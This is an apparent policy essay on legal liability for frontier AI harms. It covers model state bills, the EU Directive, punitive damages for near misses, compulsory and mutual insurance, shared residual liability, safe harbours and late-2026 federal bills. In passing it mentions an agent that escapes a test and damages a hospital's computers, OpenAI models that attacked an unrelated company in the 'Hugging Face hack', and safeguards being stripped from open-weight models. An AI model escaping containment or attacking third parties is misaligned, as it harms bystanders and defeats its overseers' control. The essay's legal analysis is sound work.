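The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a template for American states, separate from the institute's bill on catastrophic harm. It sets no minimum number of victims. It defines a frontier model as a product, treats harmful outputs as part of that product, and makes the developer the manufacturer. This would settle whether words can count as a product under state product law, but a state can't remove First Amendment protection by calling speech a product.

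The bill keeps each state's existing tests for defects and adds factors for the court to consider, such as whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time and whether the developer tested it properly. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If they couldn't produce them, the court could assume the missing records were unfavourable, which would discourage companies from avoiding written evidence.

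Someone who makes a "substantial alteration" to a model takes the developer's place as manufacturer for the resulting harm. The developer has to prove that the change caused the harm and that it materially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning (further training on new examples) doesn't count, and neither does any change the developer should have known would become possible once it released the model.

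Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and sells it to someone who uses it to poison a neighbour. Developers know that people remove safeguards in this way, so the original developer would still count as the manufacturer. The exception covers only changes the developer had no reason to expect, so it may almost never apply when someone removes safeguards from an open-weight model. That gives developers a strong reason to test how dangerous a model is without safeguards, but it could also prevent some useful releases.

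The EU Directive treats the same case differently. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it becomes liable as a manufacturer. The original developer can still be liable if its own version was defective. However, the Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A non-profit laboratory that gave the model away could therefore owe nothing, while the start-up that sold it would be liable. The institute's bill has no such exemption.

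The bill also defines a frontier developer too broadly, including anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model arguably controls it, which could make the hospital a manufacturer. That would undercut the bill's aim of stopping developers from passing liability on to their customers, so the institute should narrow the definition.

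### From one death to thousands

Some of these rules would carry over fairly well to a single large disaster. If a terrorist used one model to release a pathogen, investigators could examine the attacker's conversations, and their findings about the defect would help every victim. Victims wouldn't need to have used the model, because product liability also protects bystanders. But a test based on an ordinary consumer's expectations would work poorly, because few people have any expectation of how a model should respond to a virologist. Courts would do better to ask whether a safer design was available.

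Harm spread thinly across many victims is much harder to fit into these rules. If a model made thousands of small frauds slightly more successful, each victim would face the problem in the second row of the table. American courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on proof. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a harmful drug, with each liable in proportion to its market share, because she couldn't identify which company had made the pills her mother took. That approach works less well for AI because models differ greatly in what they will help with, whereas the pills were essentially identical. Courts could instead make a developer pay for the share of attacks its model probably added, 30 out of 80 in the example, but they would need reliable estimates of that share.

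Institutions that have to manage a product's wider harms may have no claim. A California appeals court has refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over social media's effects on children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Schools that had to deal with chatbots' effects on many of their pupils could face the same obstacle.

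The EU Directive would also leave out much of the damage from an attack on infrastructure. If a defective AI system shut down a power grid for two days, the family of a man whose home ventilator stopped could claim compensation for his death, but a factory could not claim for €5 million in lost production. The Directive excludes nuclear accidents that are covered by international conventions, but no such convention exists for AI accidents.

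## Harms too large to pay for, and laws that limit liability

A victim who wins in court can collect only what the developer and its insurers have. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it can't pay the full amount it owes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, explains that victims then go partly unpaid and that the company takes too little care, because damage beyond what it could pay costs it nothing.

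Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at about $125 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could cover Katrina's damage but only about 6% of the pandemic's cost. In practice it would pay less, since its shares would probably collapse once investors learned what its model had done.

### Where deterrence stops

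Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a precaution would halve that chance (the numbers are invented).

| | Everyone's loss | Developer's own loss |
|---|---|---|
| If the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| On average, without the precaution | $1 billion | $50 million |
| On average, with the precaution | $500 million | $25 million |
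| What the precaution saves | $500 million | $25 million |

If the precaution costs $40 million, it is well worth the money for society. But under strict liability, the developer would save only $25 million by taking it, so it would not take it.

Negligence gives the developer a little more incentive to take care here, as Steven Shavell showed in 1986. If this precaution is all that reasonable care requires, a developer that takes it owes nothing after a disaster, so it saves the whole $50 million. It would therefore pay $40 million for the precaution, but not $60 million. Strict liability can thus give a developer less reason than negligence does to guard against the largest harms, which are the harms that supporters of strict liability worry about most. But negligence loses this advantage if a court couldn't identify the missing precaution, which may often be true of new AI risks.

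Some harms would leave no court to sue in. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who argues for strict liability, told AXRP that he groups extinction with disasters that stop the legal system from working and damages too large to insure. Executives who caused extinction would die too, but Weil points out that their deaths matter much less to them than eight billion deaths matter to the world.

### Punitive damages for near misses

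Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe through lawsuits over smaller incidents. They would pay through punitive damages, which courts can already award on top of compensation to punish or deter.

Suppose a weakness in a model creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1% chance of a much smaller incident whose victims can sue.

- Expected harm from the catastrophe: $10 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $100 million
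- Punitive damages after the smaller incident: $100 million ÷ 1% = $10 billion

The developer would have a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, which is $100 million on average, so it would have the right incentive to reduce the risk even though nobody could collect $10 trillion from it.

The result depends heavily on how common the smaller incidents are. The award would be $1 billion if their probability were 10%, but $100 billion if it were 0.1%, and few developers could pay that much, so the original problem would return. The method therefore works only if dangerous models usually fail in small ways first. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no smaller incident for which to award damages.

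The smaller incident also has to be related to the catastrophe. Weil would award the most in cases where preventing the incident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. If an agent escapes from a test and damages a hospital's computers, better containment would have prevented that damage and might prevent a far worse escape. But fixing a chatbot that told someone the wrong dose of a painkiller probably wouldn't reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so the victim should get ordinary compensation.

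Juries would have to estimate probabilities on which experts disagree widely. Weil replies that the estimates needn't be accurate, as long as their errors don't lean in one direction. That is reasonable only if the developer can pay every possible award. Suppose nine juries in ten would award $1 billion and the tenth would award $91 billion. The average award is the intended $10 billion, but a developer with $20 billion would pay only $2.9 billion on average.

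The intrusions of 2026 were the kind of warning Weil has in mind. But the victims probably had no tort claim for the cost of investigating the intrusions, and courts generally don't award punitive damages without an underlying claim. To cover many near misses, Weil's proposal would therefore need a wider duty of care, like the one Ramakrishnan proposes for AI agents.

### Constitutional limits

Under current law, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless would not owe them. A state could relax that rule, but it would still be bound by the limits the U.S. Supreme Court has drawn from the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

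In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 when BMW sold him a repainted car as new. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what fines the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid.

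If the smaller incident in the example did $100 million of damage, a limit of nine times compensation would allow $900 million in punitive damages. With a 1% chance of the incident, the developer would expect to pay $9 million in punitive damages for a risk that costs the world $100 million.

When setting punitive damages, courts can sometimes count harm that nearly happened. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that the potential harm must be to the person suing. A power company could perhaps cite the $5 billion it might have lost, but not the trillions others might have lost. Nearly all the harm in a catastrophe falls on people outside the lawsuit, so this rule is a more serious obstacle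 for Weil than the ratio.

A legislature might avoid both problems by collecting the money as a fine. The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines, but courts compare a fine with the gravity of the offence, not with one victim's loss. The state could also impose a fine when no victim had a claim, as after most of the 2026 intrusions. A fine based on expected harm would be new, and a court might still reject it, but it seems to suit Weil's idea better than punitive damages do.

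### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to carry insurance before they train or release a powerful model. The insurance could then compensate victims even if the developer went bankrupt. An insurer that expected to pay if a disaster happened would also charge careless developers more, or refuse to cover a model until its developer had tested it.

The main weakness is the size of the policies, which Weil told AXRP tend to top out at about $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, that would cover 1,000 deaths. It would also add only a fifth to what the $50 billion developer could already pay. Compulsory insurance would therefore make the most difference for smaller developers, who might otherwise be able to pay almost nothing.

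Weil would use insurance to decide where punitive damages begin. A court would start by assuming that little of the risk was insurable. If a developer proved that it could buy a $100 billion policy, ordinary compensation would cover harm up to that amount, and punitive damages would reflect only the risk of harm above it. This would give developers a reason to look for more insurance.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. According to Kierans and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can get. The operator of each large reactor buys $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. In return for the cap, victims of a serious release of radiation can receive compensation without proving fault.

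Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, roughly twelve times the American cap. Taxpayers or victims would have to bear the costs above the cap. Nuclear insurers can rely on fixed sites, a licence for every reactor and decades of accident records. AI insurers have none of these, so they would find it much harder to set a fair premium.

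Some insurers have been trying to avoid AI risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but the reason for them also applies to developers. Unlike a typical factory fire, one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day.

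If commercial insurers won't sell enough cover, developers could insure one another. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) propose a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. They argue that lawsuits mostly end in settlements drafted by lawyers, and that nobody investigates what went wrong. A mutual would have experts to investigate and its own money at stake. But a handful of developers can't spread a loss very far, and members who expect to need leniency later may go easy on each other now.

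### Making other developers pay

Friedman would go beyond voluntary insurance. Under his plan, if one frontier company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay in full, the others would have to cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each was. He takes the idea from the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. The nuclear industry's shared contributions work similarly.

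Suppose developer A causes $400 billion in damage and can pay only $100 billion. The other three developers owe the remaining $300 billion, and a formula sets their shares at 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Developer | Share of the remainder | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A, which caused the harm | | $100 billion |
| B | 50% | $150 billion |
| C | 30% | $90 billion |
| D | 20% | $60 billion |

Victims would receive four times as much as A could pay alone. B, C and D would also have a strong reason to worry about A's safety before any harm occurred. Friedman expects them to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. At present a developer that slows down to work on safety risks losing ground to competitors, so an agreement binding all of them could help. He suggests explicitly exempting such agreements from competition law.

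A may take more risks if others will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others should owe nothing until A has spent everything it has, so that A loses as much as under ordinary liability. He has doubts about this rule because a failing company might be close to a major safety discovery, or a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its staff and models. He therefore considers letting the others start paying earlier, perhaps through loans that A must repay.

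Requiring A to run out of money first looks like the better rule. Bankruptcy doesn't always close a company, since American courts can let it keep operating while they reorganise its debts. And if developers believed their work was too important for them to be allowed to fail, the most ambitious would have the least reason to be careful.

The formula is a bigger problem. Friedman suggests basing it on computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. These measure a company's size much better than its carelessness. If B spent $1 billion on safety and stayed the same size, its share would still be 50%. To reward B for that work, the formula would have to include test results, incidents or audit findings, but developers would then have a reason to hide that information.

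B would also need to know what was happening inside A, which keeps its methods secret. An insider at A could tell B, but the whistleblower laws described earlier protect reports to officials and managers, not to competitors. B would therefore have to rely mostly on outside audits to monitor A.

The plan raises the limit on what victims can collect, perhaps by a lot, but it can't deter harms beyond the new limit, because even the whole industry has limited assets. Paying for a pandemic on the scale of the coronavirus would bankrupt every developer in the table, and a smaller AI disaster could bring down all their share prices at once. A foreign developer with no American assets could stay out of the scheme. As Friedman says, the plan also relies on courts finding companies liable.

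### How safe harbours work

The proposals so far would make developers pay more. A safe harbour instead shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. If a victim sues after a breach, the company can defend itself by proving that its security programme reasonably followed a recognised standard.

A safe harbour can be narrow or very generous, depending on its conditions and on whom victims can still sue. The federal RISE Act of 2025, as reproduced on congress.wiki, would shield developers from claims over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve clients, except in cases of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. An injured patient could still sue the doctor. The AI LEAD Act, another federal bill from 2025, would protect deployers more cautiously. According to National Law Review, a deployer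 could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent, so the victim could still collect damages from the developer.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois bill SB 3444 would shield developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. It covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. According to Tech Newsday, the two main conditions are that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and that it had published safety and transparency reports.

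OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said this approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Another representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. The bill would stop applying if Congress passed an overlapping law. But Niedermeyer's argument for uniform rules doesn't justify weak ones, since Congress could also make every developer in the country strictly liable.

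The first condition removes liability for ordinary negligence. A company is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and consciously ignores it. If a developer carelessly skipped a test that would have revealed the danger, its victims might get nothing, because the developer didn't know about the danger. A developer could therefore reduce its liability by learning less about its model.

An internal warning would therefore matter even more than it does under negligence. If an engineer had told managers about the danger, the victims could use the engineer's evidence to argue that the company was reckless and had lost its protection, and without that evidence they might have no case.

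The second condition, publication, is a weak test of safety because a developer could publish an honest report showing that its precautions were poor. The report would help regulators and customers, but it wouldn't make the model safer or compensate anyone harmed. A cautious company could also promise very little, because ignoring its own published rules might be evidence of recklessness.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm would make developers pay without proof of fault, while SB 3444 would often shield them from liability for disasters of roughly the same size, even if they were at fault. SB 3444 has been stalled in committee since May, and Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which has no such shield.

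### The case for safe harbours and against them

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it lets a careful company know in advance what the law requires, which negligence law does not. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner liable for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one. Similarly, even if a developer follows every industry standard today, a jury could decide years later that those standards were inadequate.

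A good safe harbour would also reward developers for adopting demanding standards. Kierans and colleagues think that liability caps like the nuclear industry's could encourage AI companies to accept certification and document their risks. This might achieve more than lawsuits, because companies would take precautions before anyone was hurt. It would also help small companies that can't afford to defend unpredictable cases.

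But developers already have some reason to follow standards. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts give weight to voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, when deciding what was reasonable. A safe harbour would make it certain that following a standard protects a developer from liability. That certainty is worth having only if the standard is good enough to replace the court's judgement.

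For frontier AI it probably isn't yet. Suppose a standard from January 2027 requires tests for help with biological weapons, and in June a developer notices that its new model is unusually good at attacking power grids. If the standard doesn't mention power grids, a developer with a complete safe harbour has no financial reason to investigate. Friedman warns that rules based on a model's size can become outdated in the same way, once smaller models gain dangerous abilities. Companies also know more about their models than regulators do, so they would have a lot of influence over the standard.

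The other objection is that a safe harbour moves the loss to the victims, who had no say in the precautions. The US Congress addressed this problem for vaccines in 1986 by limiting lawsuits against manufacturers and setting up a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A tax on the use of frontier models could fund similar compensation for moderate harms, but it wouldn't fix outdated standards or raise enough money to cover a trillion-dollar disaster.

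A weaker safe harbour would avoid most of these problems. Developers that passed an independent audit could be exempt from punitive damages, or courts could presume that they had been careful unless victims proved otherwise. Careful companies would gain some certainty, and victims could still claim compensation.

### Federal proposals in late 2026

The Trump administration favours liability as an alternative to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, think existing liability law would work better. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and that there are few precedents on how careful AI companies have to be. A deeper problem with relying on liability alone is that it deters least when the harm is too large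 for anyone to pay for, whereas a power to stop a dangerous release doesn't depend on the developer's assets.

Congress has considered several proposals that would add such a power, and their treatment of state law has changed quickly. Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In June, the draft Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

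Senate leaders considered a similar approach in September. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. This duty differs from the duty of care in a negligence case because the government would enforce it, and victims might gain no new right to sue.

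By early December the three main bills had dropped this approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that none of them would preempt stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main duty on developers | Liability to victims | Would it override state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
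| Senate talks, September | Prove reasonable precautions on request | None reported | Yes, on certain AI risks |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | None reported | Not stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | None reported | Not stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Meet government safety standards | For models' unintended actions against third parties | Not stronger state laws |

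The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released its draft text on 2 December. The bill includes civil penalties, and Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Its liability rule fits the Hugging Face hack well, since OpenAI's models attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, but it fits other cases less well. If a model helps a terrorist with a pathogen, a court might not call the result an unintended action by the model, because the user intended it. A teenager who dies after talking to a chatbot was its user and may not count as a third party. Families in such cases would probably still depend on state law.

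*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a separate draft bill from Trahan, who sponsors the revised FRONTIER Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The bill is called the CLAIM Act. None of these liability rules would by itself enable a developer to pay for a catastrophe, so each would work better with compulsory insurance or a fund.

Leaving state laws in place may not be enough to protect lawsuits. Weil warns that judges sometimes treat a federal safety scheme as replacing tort claims, and recommends a savings clause, which expressly preserves them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred an injured patient's claims about a federally approved medical device because the federal device statute overrode differing state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a claim over an approved drug because Congress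 had not overridden such suits. A developer with federal approval under the MONITOR Act would probably argue, as in *Riegel*, that the federal law bars state claims, so the Act's sponsor should make sure the text rules that argument out.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In September, President Trump said the government already had adequate powers over AI companies, which suggests he might veto new rules. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bills not enacted by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, which means July 2028 at the earliest if the next Congress passes it.
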